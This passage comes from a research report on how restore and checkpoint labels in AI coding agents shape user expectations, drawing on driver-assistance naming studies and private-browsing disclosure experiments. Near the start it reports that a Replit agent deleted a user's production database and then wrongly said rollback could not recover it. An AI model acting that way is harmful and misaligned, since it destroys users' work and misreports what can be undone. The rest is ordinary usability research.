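Users can also make the opposite mistake and think they have lost code that still exists. Replit disabled rollback in older chats, and a reply on the company's behalf in *Rollback Disabled and Suggestion to Create a New Chat* explained that several chats about one project create separate branches of its history. While rollback was available in all of them, Replit received a "huge backlog of support tickets" from people who thought they had wiped their code by branching. The code was still in the project's history, but most users did not know how such a history works. The reply gave no number of tickets, but it is the only evidence here that comes from the maker's own support records and so does not depend on who chose to post.

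A user's expectation can also come from the agent itself. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted the production database of the investor Jason Lemkin. According to LatestLY (2025), Lemkin wrote that Replit had assured him that a rollback could not restore the database and that all earlier versions were gone. The rollback then worked, so the feature's name had suggested the outcome more accurately than the agent did.

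### How much weight the reports can bear

People who got back what they wanted seldom start a thread about it, and nobody has published how many restores users make, so the reports cannot show how common a misunderstanding is. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) has the same limit, though its collection is larger. Hapuarachchi looked for public evidence of eight ways of recovering from failure in 50 agent systems and found 128 reports of real use, at most one for each method in each system. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and 10 were unclear. For rollback and undo, one report in 15 described a full recovery.

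Hapuarachchi stresses that these are not failure rates, because 98 of the 128 findings rest only on GitHub issues, which users mostly filed when something had broken. AI models did the classifying, and Hapuarachchi checked every final label without a second human reader. The study recorded outcomes, not what users had believed beforehand.

Two of Hapuarachchi's cases show how hard it is to tell a defect from intended behavior. A user of the coding agent Kilo Code found that "revert" undid the main agent's edits but not those of its subagents, and an Aider user lost uncommitted work to /undo. Hapuarachchi counts both controls as working as designed, but the Aider loss may have come from the /undo defect that was fixed in version 0.27.0.

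Users fill in the "Expected Behavior" field after the loss, when they know what they wanted, so it records what they are demanding at least as much as what they believed beforehand. In one Cursor report, the whole entry is "recover my file!!!". A user who writes that a restore should return every file may never have thought about its scope before pressing the button.

Few of the users mention the wording. P.N and Edmund do, and the reply about what counts as "a restore" is based on the meaning of the word. Others appeal to how the product used to behave, including the users who lost work after editing a message, could no longer reapply changes, or found that restore stopped working after an update. Past experience explains their expectations better than the name does.

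None of these users complained that a restore had failed to take back an email or a published package. They expected files, conversations, databases and review marks to return, all of which a program could in principle restore. This fits the earlier finding about door icons, where people made plausible errors but not absurd ones. The evidence is weak, though, because coding agents may seldom send email, and users who expected a restore to do the impossible might be too embarrassed to report it.

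### Studies of people using agents

No published survey, interview study or experiment appears to have tested different labels for a restore control or measured what users think a checkpoint covers. Recent work on undo and agents mostly examines what the software can do rather than what users believe about it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions by whether a system can restore the earlier state exactly, compensate for the change, recover only with difficulty or not recover at all. *UndoBench* (2026) tests how well agents recover in 36 workflows, including payments and messaging.

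The best observations of users come from *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025), in which 31 people who had never used an AI agent worked with either Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, or Manus, a general-purpose agent. Each participant thought aloud while working on two tasks drawn from planning a holiday, making slides and budgeting 2,000 dollars, with 20 minutes for each. Most completed the tasks and rated the products well.

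Participants often overestimated or underestimated what the agents could do. One believed that Manus needed source material for a slide deck and was surprised when it did the research itself. Another misunderstood Operator's "Take Over" button, which let the user control the agent's browser. Operator asked the participant to press it to sign in to a slide-making service, but the participant thought it was telling them to make the slides and complained that the agent was "throwing the job back at me". "Rewind" has a similar problem, since both labels name an action without specifying how much of the work it covers.

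Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one operational error, and many had trouble recovering. When Operator failed, it usually froze without an error message, so some users did not notice the failure, and others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. Several thought that starting again would be faster than asking the agent to correct its work. Some hesitated to message Manus while it was working because they worried it would lose its progress.

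The study shows that newcomers can finish a task, rate the product highly and still misunderstand its controls. It did not test checkpoints, and most of its participants were not programmers, so it cannot show what a Cursor user expects from "Restore Checkpoint". Programmers probably know more about files and version control, but the "automated Git" thread suggests that this knowledge does not always carry over to checkpoints.

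Exarhakos and colleagues interviewed developers who program with AI assistants, a group closer to the users of agent checkpoints. Some relied on Git, but one found committing after every AI change "annoying" and often forgot. Two asked the assistant to revert its changes, which worked poorly for large ones. The researchers then built EvoGraph, a tool that records code and prompts together as a branching graph, and had 20 people program with it and with an ordinary chat interface. Participants felt that the graph made exploring safer and reported a lower mental load. However, EvoGraph differs in design from the checkpoint features discussed here, and feeling safer doesn't show whether participants knew which changes they would reverse by returning to an earlier node.

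The closest experiment on wording tested descriptions of a whole agent rather than names for a restore feature. Shome and colleagues cite work by Khadpe and colleagues, who found that the metaphor used to describe a conversational AI agent affected people's willingness to adopt it, and that metaphors suggesting high competence could make them less willing. A description can therefore change how people respond to an AI product, but adopting an assistant is a different decision from trusting a button to bring back a deleted folder.

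## How names and explanations shaped expectations in cars and browsers

Researchers have tested how wording affects expectations in two other fields where a name can suggest more than the product does. Carmakers sell driver-assistance systems under names such as "Autopilot", and web browsers have a "private" mode that hides less than many users think. Most of the car studies compare names, while the main browser study kept the name fixed and changed the disclosure.

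### What drivers infer from a name alone

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. A Level 2 system can steer and control the car's speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Cars on sale in 2019 offered Level 2 at most, and makers gave their systems very different names.

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, telephoned 2,005 drivers to ask about five of those names. The sample was nationally representative, and each driver answered questions about two names chosen at random (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). The interviewers asked whether various behaviours would be safe while the system was on, without mentioning the make of car or explaining what the system did (IIHS, 2019, *New studies highlight driver confusion about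 automated systems*).

Forty-eight per cent of people thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", the name Tesla uses, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the other names. People were also most likely to think it safe to look at the scenery, read a book, text or talk on a cellphone with "Autopilot". Six per cent thought they could take a nap with "Autopilot", compared with 3 per cent for the other systems.

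Each person heard randomly chosen names, so the differences very probably come from the names rather than the respondents. But the words' ordinary meanings may not explain them. Some respondents had probably heard of "Autopilot" in news about Tesla, and may have associated the name with the company's reputation.

Other naming studies had similar findings. Nees (2018), in *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, asked an online sample of drivers to rate 13 terms on a scale from 1 (the human driver is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is entirely responsible). Drivers rated each term separately for steering, for accelerating and braking, and for monitoring. In several cases the ratings did not match the term's technical definition. Singer and Jenness (2020) review this research in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially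 Automated Driving System* and report that consumers in Nees's work linked "Autopilot" to higher levels of automation than the names of other Level 2 systems. They also cite a 2017 study by Abraham, Seppelt and colleagues, which found that names can influence how drivers expect to share responsibility with the system.

### What owners believe

Tesla objected that the IIHS survey did not represent owners or people who had used Autopilot. Phys.org's *Study: Tesla Autopilot misleading, overestimated more than similar technology* (2019) also quotes the company's remark that IIHS presumably objects to the name "Automobile" too. Nobody now takes "automobile" to mean a car that drives itself, but the survey answers about taking one's hands off the wheel suggest that many people still took "Autopilot" literally.

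Few respondents to the telephone survey had driven a car with a Level 2 system, so a later IIHS survey of about 600 owners, roughly 200 for each of three systems, is stronger evidence about owners. Vice's *People think their cars are self driving even though they're not* gives the share who were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The table compares those figures with the ones from the telephone survey.

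| Name | Maker | Thought hands off the wheel was safe, knowing only the name | Owners comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Tesla | 48% | 42% |
| ProPilot Assist | Nissan | 33% | 12% |
| Driving Assistant Plus | BMW | 27% | Not surveyed |
| Super Cruise | Cadillac | 27% | 53% |
| Traffic Jam Assist | Audi, Acura | 21% | Not surveyed |

The two columns are based on different questions, so their figures cannot be subtracted from each other, but the order of the systems changes noticeably between them. People surveyed by telephone did not think "Super Cruise" sounded especially capable, yet its owners were the most inclined to treat the car as self-driving. The design of the system probably explains much of this. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera checks that they are looking ahead, whereas the other four systems warn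 drivers who let go. The 27 per cent who thought they could let go with Super Cruise were therefore right, and the name had led most of the others to underestimate it. Driving for miles without touching the wheel gives owners a stronger reason than the name does to think that the car drives itself.

People who trust automation may also be more likely to buy it. Even so, the 42 per cent for Autopilot weakens Tesla's objection, because these people owned the car and still did not know what it could do.

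### A test drive under two names

Singer and Jenness put 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system into a Cadillac with Super Cruise. They covered the car's logos and told half the drivers that the system was called "DriveAssist" and the other half "AutonoDrive". Everyone received the same essential safety information, in a booklet, a video or a demonstration drive, but the emphasis differed. In the DriveAssist video, the driver rested her hands on her lap near the wheel and the narrator stressed the system's limits. In the AutonoDrive video, she smiled with her hands behind her head, and the narrator read the limits quickly in a flat tone.

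After this training, 88 of the 90 knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over. But in all eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision. In most of these situations, the system was unlikely to avoid one without the driver's help.

The participants then drove about 31 miles on a motorway with a researcher beside them. The AutonoDrive group had both hands off the wheel 88 per cent of the time, and the DriveAssist group 77 per cent. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so the difference indicates more confidence, not misuse. When the system handed back control without advance warning, the two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they took the wheel.

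This experiment cannot isolate the effect of the name, because the researchers changed the name, the pictures, the wording and the demonstrator's manner together. In the AutonoDrive group, 42 per cent thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11 per cent of the DriveAssist group. Yet the AutonoDrive group overestimated the system more. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognise it as misleading. However, they compared whole groups, so the people who recognised the name as misleading may not be the ones who overestimated the system.

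Driving the car corrected few of these beliefs. The groups differed on all eight collision situations before the drive and on only three afterwards, mainly because the DriveAssist group had become more confident about five of the situations. The AutonoDrive group's answers had not changed significantly. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly expected the car to slow down for a tight curve rose from 27 to 62 per cent. The road was easy and the weather dry, so hardly anyone met a situation that the system could not handle. Singer and Jenness think that a pleasant drive may have raised people's general opinion of the system.

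They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Beggiato and Krems on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Each of the 51 participants read a description that was accurate, left out possible problems, or added problems that did not exist. Over three simulator drives in six weeks, all three groups' beliefs became more accurate. The group whose description left out the problems trusted the system less with each drive and ended up trusting it least. In a later study by Beggiato and colleagues, 15 people drove the same real route ten times over two months. They tended to forget limits of the system that they had learned about in training but never encountered on the road.

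Something similar could happen with checkpoints. A programmer may read on Anthropic's page that a rewind does not undo shell commands, and then spend a month rewinding only ordinary edits. By the time the agent deletes a folder with a shell command, the programmer may have forgotten the exception.

### What a regulator decided about "Autopilot"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising in November 2023. After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced in December that the department had adopted this conclusion. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV reduced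 the penalty and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before suspending its dealer licence.

According to the Daily Dot, the judge wrote that a reasonable consumer would probably think a car with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could travel safely without a human driver's "constant, undivided attention". Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that the judge also found Tesla had used ambiguity intentionally. "Rewind" and "restore" are ambiguous too, but nobody has shown that the makers of coding agents chose them to mislead.

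Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), published on 17 February, says that the company had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had sued to overturn the decision on 13 February. According to Tech Times' *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Marketing Restrictions* (2026), Tesla argues that it tells customers several times during a purchase that the cars are not fully autonomous, and that regulators failed to show that the names had misled anyone.

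The dispute is over whether a disclosure makes up for a name, and the AutonoDrive experiment gives some support to each side. Nearly everyone given accurate information knew they had to keep watching the road, which favours Tesla. But an enthusiastic presentation still raised their estimate of what the car could do.

The ruling is weaker evidence about names than the surveys, because it concerned what a reasonable consumer would be likely to believe, not how many people did. It also covered a sentence in Tesla's advertising about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", so it was not about the names alone. Adding "(Supervised)" resembles adding the scope to a restore label, but the DMV gave no measurement of whether drivers understood the longer name better.

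### Thirteen explanations of private browsing

In private mode, a browser does not keep a session's history, cookies and temporary files after the session ends. This hides the session from other people who use the same computer, but websites, the internet provider and, on a work network, the employer can still see what the user does. Most browsers explain some of this in a full-page disclosure whenever the user opens a private window. That page has much more room for explanation than a restore button does.

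*Your Secrets Are Safe* (Wu, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), a paper for The Web Conference, tested how well such disclosures work. The researchers recruited 460 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to imagine a new browser called Onyx. Each person saw one of 13 disclosures. Twelve came word for word from Brave, Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Opera and Safari, with only the browser's name changed. The researchers wrote the control, which gave only vague assurances, such as the claim that the mode "protects your privacy and keeps you safe".

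Participants then predicted what would happen in 20 situations involving a man named Brian, who had just installed Onyx on a new computer. In one, he put two items in an online shopping cart and closed the browser, and participants said whether the items would still be there when he returned. The table shows some of the mistakes people made across all the disclosures.

| Mistaken belief about private mode | Share of participants |
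|---|---|
| Google would not save the searches of a user logged in to a Google account | 56.3% |
| The browser's list of downloads would still show a downloaded file | 51.7% |
| New bookmarks would disappear | 46.5% |
| Websites could not estimate the user's location | 40.2% |
| An employer could not track browsing on its own network | 37.0% |
| Private mode gave more protection against viruses | 27.1% |
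| The government could not track browsing | 22.6% |
| The internet provider could not track browsing | 22.0% |
| The history menu would show the pages visited | 5.2% |
| Downloaded files would disappear | 2.8% |

The figure for bookmarks is too high, because a typing error made some participants think that the question was about a different browser.

Most of those who were wrong about Google searches reasoned that private mode does not save the search history, confusing the record on Brian's computer with the one at Google. Someone who expects "rewind" to restore a remote database would be making the same kind of mistake, assuming that a change to local storage applies everywhere.

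Wu and colleagues point out that people did well where they could see the effect on their own computer, as with the history menu, and worse where they could not see it. One participant had tested her belief by searching for something in private mode. The search did not come up later as a suggestion, so she concluded that Google had not recorded it, though it probably had. In their presentation slides, Wu and colleagues summarize the lesson as "Understanding comes from interaction".

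Two of the most common mistakes do not fit this explanation well. Users can see their downloads and bookmarks in the browser, yet about half of the participants were wrong about each, though the typing error may account for part of the bookmark figure. Perhaps people learn only from effects they have reason to check. Someone who uses private mode to hide a visit from their family will check the history menu but may never open the list of downloads.

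### How much the better explanations helped

Wu and colleagues scored 14 of the 20 situations, leaving out six where the right answer depended on the browser or the circumstances. The average number of correct answers was 10.4 for people who saw the control, 11.1 for those who saw Chrome's current desktop disclosure, and 11.3 for those who saw the version it had recently replaced. No other disclosure was significantly better than the control, and average scores for three of the mobile disclosures were slightly, but not significantly, lower. After adjusting for age, gender and similar factors, the researchers estimated that either of these Chrome disclosures added about one correct answer.

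They suggest that Chrome did better because its text addressed likely misunderstandings and listed who could still see the user's activity. However, Brave's and Firefox's desktop disclosures contained similar warnings, and their estimated benefits of 0.8 and 0.9 of an answer were close to Chrome's 1.1, though not statistically significant. With about 35 people per disclosure, the study could not reliably tell such small effects apart. It is safer to conclude that several explicit disclosures probably helped a little than that only Chrome's did.

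The answers to individual questions show more clearly what an explicit warning can do. Firefox's desktop text warned that an employer or internet provider could still know which pages the user visited. Its mobile text left out this warning and advertised "tracking protection", which blocks some trackers on web pages.

| Participants who thought private mode would stop tracking by | Firefox desktop | Firefox mobile |
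|---|---|---|
| The internet provider | 5.9% | 37.1% |
| An employer | 17.1% | 45.7% |
| The government | 8.6% | 42.9% |

Neither text mentioned the government, so people seem to have extended the warning, or the promise, to a similar case.

Explanations could also create misunderstandings. Firefox's desktop disclosure said that the browser would save downloads, meaning the files, but 77.1 per cent of those who read it expected the file names to stay in the browser's list too, compared with 32.4 per cent of those who saw the control. People who saw the control also gave more correct answers about targeted advertising than those who saw Chrome's text. A disclosure can therefore raise the total score while lowering the score on a single question. A maker that tested only whether users felt informed, or only for one expected misunderstanding, could miss the ones its disclosure created.

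Firefox's desktop text made people significantly more confident in their answers than the control did, but its gain in correct answers was not statistically significant.

Wu and colleagues tested Chrome's incognito text before and after a redesign. The old text told users that they "aren't invisible" and that going incognito did not hide their browsing from employers, internet providers or websites. The new one listed the same three under a heading saying that activity "might still be visible" to them. The researchers report no situation in which the redesign significantly changed people's answers. Of the two groups, only readers of the old text were significantly more confident than those who saw the control. Because both versions contained the same warnings, the comparison is evidence about layout and phrasing more than about adding information.

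The researchers blame part of the confusion on the word "private". Some participants' explanations show that they reasoned from the name. One thought a website could not collect the user's internet address because that "would defeat the purpose of privacy". But the survey used the name "private browsing mode" for everyone, whichever disclosure they saw, so it did not measure how many fewer mistakes people would have made with another name.

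Abu-Salma and Livshits (2020), in *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode*, studied the same problem by interviewing 20 people. Participants explained how they thought private mode worked, criticised the disclosures of Brave, Firefox and Chrome, and designed new ones. Most misunderstood the mode, and this affected how they used it. The researchers judged the existing texts vague and misleading, and found that none explained the mode's main security goal. According to the final paper's abstract, they also assessed the browsers' interfaces and found that these broke established design guidelines. Their criticism of Chrome is consistent with its higher score, since a text can correct one or two mistakes and still fail to explain what the feature is for. With 20 participants and no comparison of scores, the study cannot show that the improvements it suggests would work.

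### Where the comparison with a restore button holds

Respondents in the telephone survey had only a name to go on. Someone restoring a checkpoint usually has the product open, has watched at least some of the agent's work and may have restored files before. The name probably influences that person less, and users who complained on forums more often cited how the product had behaved than what the button was called. The survey is closer to the situation of a new user who has never restored anything and first sees the word after something has gone wrong.

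Some of the people who told an interviewer that they could safely read a book with "Autopilot" on might never do it. The Cadillac test drive did measure behaviour and showed a difference of 11 percentage points in hands-off driving, but the researchers had changed much more than the name.

Programmers also differ from the general public, though the browser study has only a little evidence on this. Of its 460 participants, 11.5 per cent, or about 53, had worked or studied in computing. They averaged about half a correct answer more than the others, but the group was small and the difference was not statistically significant. Expertise in one part of computing may not prevent a mistake in another. Wu and colleagues quote Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who recommended incognito mode to anyone who did not want the authorities to track them. Similarly, a programmer who knows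 that restoring a file does not restore a production database might still be wrong about whether a checkpoint can bring back files deleted by a shell command. People who build apps on Replit or AI Studio without a programming background are more like the participants in the browser study.

Participants in the browser study also saw the disclosures under better conditions than a restore dialog would offer. The researchers told them to read the text, paid them, and let them reopen it whenever they liked. A user whose project has just stopped working may press the first button that looks right, so the gain of about one answer in 14 may overstate what the same amount of text would achieve in ordinary use. On the other hand, a person who wants a deleted folder back has a strong reason to read a line about deleted folders, while someone opening a private window to buy a present may not have as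 strong a reason to read a line about internet providers.

When a disclosure leaves something out, people guess. None of the 13 disclosures mentioned browser extensions, and 69.1 per cent of participants expected extensions to stay active in private mode. At the time, whether they did depended on the browser. Cursor's documentation on checkpoints does not mention terminal commands, so its users also have to guess whether checkpoints cover them, and some will guess from their experience with another product.

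Private browsing and restoring a checkpoint differ most in the feedback they give users. Private browsing gives almost no sign of what websites and internet providers record, and Wu and colleagues say that testing this is far beyond ordinary users. After a restore, users immediately see the old text reappear in the editor. They can check whether anything else was restored by opening the folder where the templates were or looking for the missing column in the database. False beliefs about a restore should therefore be easier to correct than those about private browsing.

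That depends on the user thinking to look. In a second study from IIHS, 80 volunteers watched videos of a Mercedes dashboard and explained what its driver-assistance system was doing. Almost all understood when the system had adjusted the car's speed or detected a vehicle ahead. Most struggled to understand when it had not detected a vehicle that was still out of range, even if they had received a short introduction to the icons. Similarly, after a restore, the editor shows the files that changed back, but usually nothing marks the folder that did not.

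## Whether a restore button makes people take more risk

Users who overestimate what a restore can recover may take more risks before they ever use it. If the shop owner thinks "rewind" would bring back a deleted folder, they may see little harm in letting the agent delete files without checking them first. In 1996, Dix and colleagues argued similarly that undo in word processors can add to the danger it should reduce.

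### How undo could lead to more losses

Computers are useful partly because a small action can have a large effect, such as changing the font of a whole document with one command. But one stray key can also delete the document if the user has selected all of it. Dix and colleagues see undo as a way to make large changes with less risk.

When people can undo their actions, they explore, trying something and going back if it doesn't work. People who explore also make more mistakes, including some they would have avoided by being careful. These mistakes do little harm if undo reverses all of them, but if it sometimes fails, some will be permanent.

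The outline view in Word 5.1, which disabled undo, shows how relying on undo could lead to lost work. A writer used to having undo might delete a passage without reading it, switch to that view and be unable to recover it. Someone who had never had undo might have read the passage first. Dix and colleagues accept that an undo that works 99 per cent of the time may still be better overall than none, but say that it will lead to some losses that would not otherwise have occurred.

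Dix and colleagues' other example comes from Word 6, which could undo up to 100 steps. A user finds a mistake in a new document, opens the list of past commands and scrolls down, unsure how far to go. When the user releases the mouse, everything is undone and the page is blank. Redo would bring the text back, but the user accidentally touches the space bar before reaching the redo button. Word treats the space as a new command and clears the redo list, so the whole document is lost. Dix and colleagues conclude that the more steps a program can undo, the more the user can lose this way. They suggest asking for confirmation after a large undo, or adding a button that makes it final, placed where nobody would press it by accident.

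The Word 6 user loses the document through a slip, without having become any less careful. The same can happen with agent restores. In Copilot CLI, for example, a user who chooses the wrong prompt from the list loses every later checkpoint. The Word 5.1 example, however, depends on undo having made the writer less careful, and Dix and colleagues give no measurements of whether it does.

### How much extra carelessness would cancel the benefit

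The time lost to an agent's mistakes depends a lot on how users behave, as an example with made-up figures shows. Suppose a programmer gives an agent 100 tasks without checkpoints. Four end in a bad edit that takes an hour to repair, and one ends in a bad shell command that takes 20 hours to repair, perhaps because the programmer has to rewrite deleted work. The total loss is 4 × 1 + 1 × 20 = 24 hours.

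With checkpoints that cover only edits, the programmer loses 0.1 hours (six minutes) to each bad edit but still loses 20 hours to the bad command. The total is 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 20 = 20.4 hours, which saves the programmer 3.6 hours.

If the programmer feels safer and checks the agent's work so much less closely that both kinds of error become *k* times as frequent, the loss becomes 20.4*k* hours. This equals the original 24 hours when *k* is 24 ÷ 20.4, or about 1.18, so a rise in errors of about 18 per cent cancels the whole benefit.

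If the programmer instead knows what a restore covers, and relaxes about edits but still reads every command, only the bad edits become more frequent. The loss is then 0.4*k* + 20 hours, which reaches 24 hours only when *k* is 10, or 40 bad edits in 100 tasks.

| Situation | Bad edits | Bad commands | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checkpoints | 4 | 1 | 24.0 |
| Checkpoints, same care as before | 4 | 1 | 20.4 |
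| Checkpoints, both errors 50% more frequent | 6 | 1.5 | 30.6 |
| Checkpoints, both errors twice as frequent | 8 | 2 | 40.8 |
| Checkpoints, only bad edits twice as frequent | 8 | 1 | 20.8 |
| Checkpoints, only bad edits ten times as frequent | 40 | 1 | 24.0 |

The label could matter here, because a programmer who thinks "rewind" covers everything has no reason to treat edits and commands differently. One who knows that it covers only edits can spend less effort on them, since mistakes there are easy to undo, and stay careful with commands.

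The 18 per cent depends heavily on the time lost to the bad command. If the programmer commits to Git often and a bad command wastes only 2 hours, the loss is 6 hours without checkpoints and 2.4 with them, so errors would have to become 2.5 times as frequent to cancel the benefit. If the command damages a customer database and wastes 100 hours, a rise of less than 4 per cent would cancel it.

If checkpoints could restore more, programmers could also be more careless before losing the benefit. Suppose checkpoints could reverse half of the bad commands in six minutes each, and the other half still lost the programmer 20 hours. The expected loss would fall to about 10.5 hours, and errors would have to become about 2.3 times as frequent before the programmer was worse off than without checkpoints.

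### Why exploring can be worth the extra mistakes

The calculation includes only losses, but users also gain from taking risks. Thimbleby lists a sense of safety and encouragement to explore among the advantages of undo. If checkpoints save the programmer three minutes of checking per task, they save five hours over 100 tasks. Errors would then have to rise by about 42 per cent, not 18, to cancel the benefit. The programmer may also try designs that would otherwise seem too risky, and some will turn out better than the safe choice.

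This is common advice for programmers. *Vibe Coding vs. Agentic Coding* (2025), a review of ways to program with AI, recommends frequent Git commits as "save points" to return to when generated code introduces errors. It also recommends trying new features on separate branches, which leave the main code unchanged.

Some evidence suggests that people hold back when they lack a reliable undo. For *ECHO*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who regularly make presentations and had recently used at least two AI tools. Four were afraid that the AI would irreversibly damage a presentation that already contained a lot of work. "I don't trust it with a finished deck," said one, a management consultant. Three described AI edits that had corrupted a diagram, an animation or a linked chart, which they then had to rebuild from scratch.

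Participants used AI for drafts and minor edits but avoided it on nearly finished presentations, where it could have saved them the most time. They said they would be more willing to use AI at that stage if they could rely on undo to restore the whole document. This is a prediction about their own behaviour, but it is consistent with their avoiding AI on nearly finished work.

Fu and colleagues then built ECHO, a slide editor that saves a snapshot before every change. In their tests, undo always restored the file's earlier contents exactly. Fourteen people prepared a five-slide academic talk with ECHO and with Microsoft PowerPoint plus ChatGPT. They averaged 13.2 minutes with ECHO and 17.8 with the other tools, and reported a lower workload with ECHO.

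The experiment does not show how much of this came from the undo, because ECHO also showed users a plan of each change to approve, let them point at the object they meant, and remembered their formatting preferences. PowerPoint has its own undo command, so the experiment did not compare undo with no undo.

Participants using ECHO kept checking the AI's work even though they could reverse it. They approved about 81 per cent of the plans, and one reported reading every operation. But ECHO makes users confirm each plan, whereas a coding agent in automatic mode runs most actions without asking.

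A presentation is also much easier to restore than a software project. ECHO makes all its changes in one file, so a snapshot of that file covers everything. The interviewees asked for an undo they could rely on completely, and agent restores that miss changes made by shell commands are not that reliable.

### Experiments with undo in virtual reality

In an experiment described in *Just Undo It* (2024), 32 people built towers of blocks in virtual reality, each sharing the space with another player. Each round lasted four minutes. Depending on the round, a player could undo nothing, the moves of one chosen block, all of their own moves, or everyone's moves.

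Players found it easier to recover from mistakes when they could undo all of their own moves or everyone's than when they had no undo. They also rated their workload lower, at about 34 out of 100 compared with 40. One wrote that undo gave "confidence to take risks". Without it, players worried about mistakes and said they acted more thoughtfully.

The researchers conclude that undo makes people feel more successful without necessarily making them so. However, felt success differed significantly between the broader kinds of undo and the one-block kind, but not between undo and no undo. The towers were not significantly taller with undo. The comments suggest that players built more boldly, but the researchers did not measure how risky the towers were. Undo covered every block in the game, so a bold player whose tower collapsed could recover it.

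*UndoPort* (Müller, Ye and colleagues, 2023) found that people made more errors when they could undo their moves. In the study, 24 people collected coins in a virtual maze, teleporting from point to point. In half of the conditions, they had a button that took them back to their previous positions. The errors, which were re-entries into corridors they had already visited, occurred 0.5 times per coin with the button and 0.4 times without it, a small but significant difference. The time people took did not differ significantly.

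The undo button seems more likely to have disoriented people than to have made them choose corridors less carefully. When the view faded to black between positions, the number of errors doubled with the button, from 0.3 to 0.6. When people could see themselves moving, it was 0.4 with and without the button. If being able to go back easily had made people careless, errors should probably have risen in both cases.

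### Whether people supervise agents less

Two papers apply the risk argument to AI agents. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) focuses on the people who build agents. An agent has to estimate whether an action matches what the user wants, and its makers decide how confident it must be before it acts. If failed actions are easy to reverse, they may lower that threshold to avoid interrupting users with questions. Bhatia and Neuman compare this to risk compensation, the disputed theory that people with seat belts or better brakes drive less carefully. They propose that every rollback count permanently against the agent's reputation, much as airlines record near misses even when nobody is hurt.

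*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) extends the concern to users, who could have less incentive to monitor their agents if rollbacks were readily available. It suggests making users pay part of the cost, like an insurance deductible. This suits services such as banks, where someone else bears the cost of reversing a payment. In a coding project, the user generally bears the loss of a deleted folder, and so already has a strong reason to supervise the agent unless they wrongly believe the folder can be restored. That false belief may therefore be a greater danger in coding projects than a weak incentive.

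Neither paper offers data, and Bhatia and Neuman say nobody has measured the effect they describe. Studies of developers show how closely people supervise agents, but not how checkpoints affect that supervision. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), researchers observed 13 experienced developers, nine of whom carefully reviewed every change an agent made.

A larger survey suggests that people supervise commands less closely than code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Sixty-four per cent often approved at least one type without close review. This included 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 per cent of the others. The difference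 between the groups was not significant.

Many of these developers were careful with edits and relaxed about commands, the opposite of what the favourable version of the calculation assumes. Still, approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, and the figures are self-reported.

Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Among those aware of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This makes it less likely that a clearer label would make users more careful. A label might still help, because telling users that the restore button will not reverse the command in front of them is more specific than a general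 awareness that agents sometimes cause harm.

The survey also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 34 (19 per cent) mentioned ways to limit or undo damage. Wu and colleagues recommend that agent makers provide checkpoints and rollback for code and other actions, so that developers don't have to catch every problem before approving the agent's work. Developers would then supervise less and undo more mistakes afterwards, which is sensible for a bad edit but not for an email to forty customers, because a rollback can't unsend it.

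No published study appears to have compared how closely people supervise the same agent with and without checkpoints. The link between what users believe about a restore and how they behave has been argued for but not measured. Comparing users before and after a product introduced checkpoints would not settle the question, because products often change in other ways at the same time. For example, Cursor improved its checkpoints and introduced automatic terminal commands in the same release.

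Counting approvals alone could also mislead. In usage records cited by Wu and colleagues, experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than newer users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. An experiment would need to assign checkpoints at random and record both approvals and interruptions. To test whether beliefs matter, it would also have to vary what people were told a restore covers. Harmful commands are rare, so the researchers would probably have to plant some and see who stopped them.

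## More precise labels for checkpoint controls

A programmer who knows that a restore covers only edits can worry less about edits and keep reading commands, so makers have reason to state more plainly what a restore covers. Mancini and colleagues wrote that with undo it is not always clear "how and on which objects it acts". Makers can give this information in an option's name, in a dialog before the restore, in a message afterward, or beside each agent action before it runs.

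### Naming what returns

Each option in Claude Code's menu includes what it restores, as in "Restore code" and "Restore conversation". Google does much the same in Gemini CLI, with "Rewind conversation" and "Revert code changes". A user can see from either menu that the conversation and the files are separate choices, which P.N discovered in AI Studio only after several restores.

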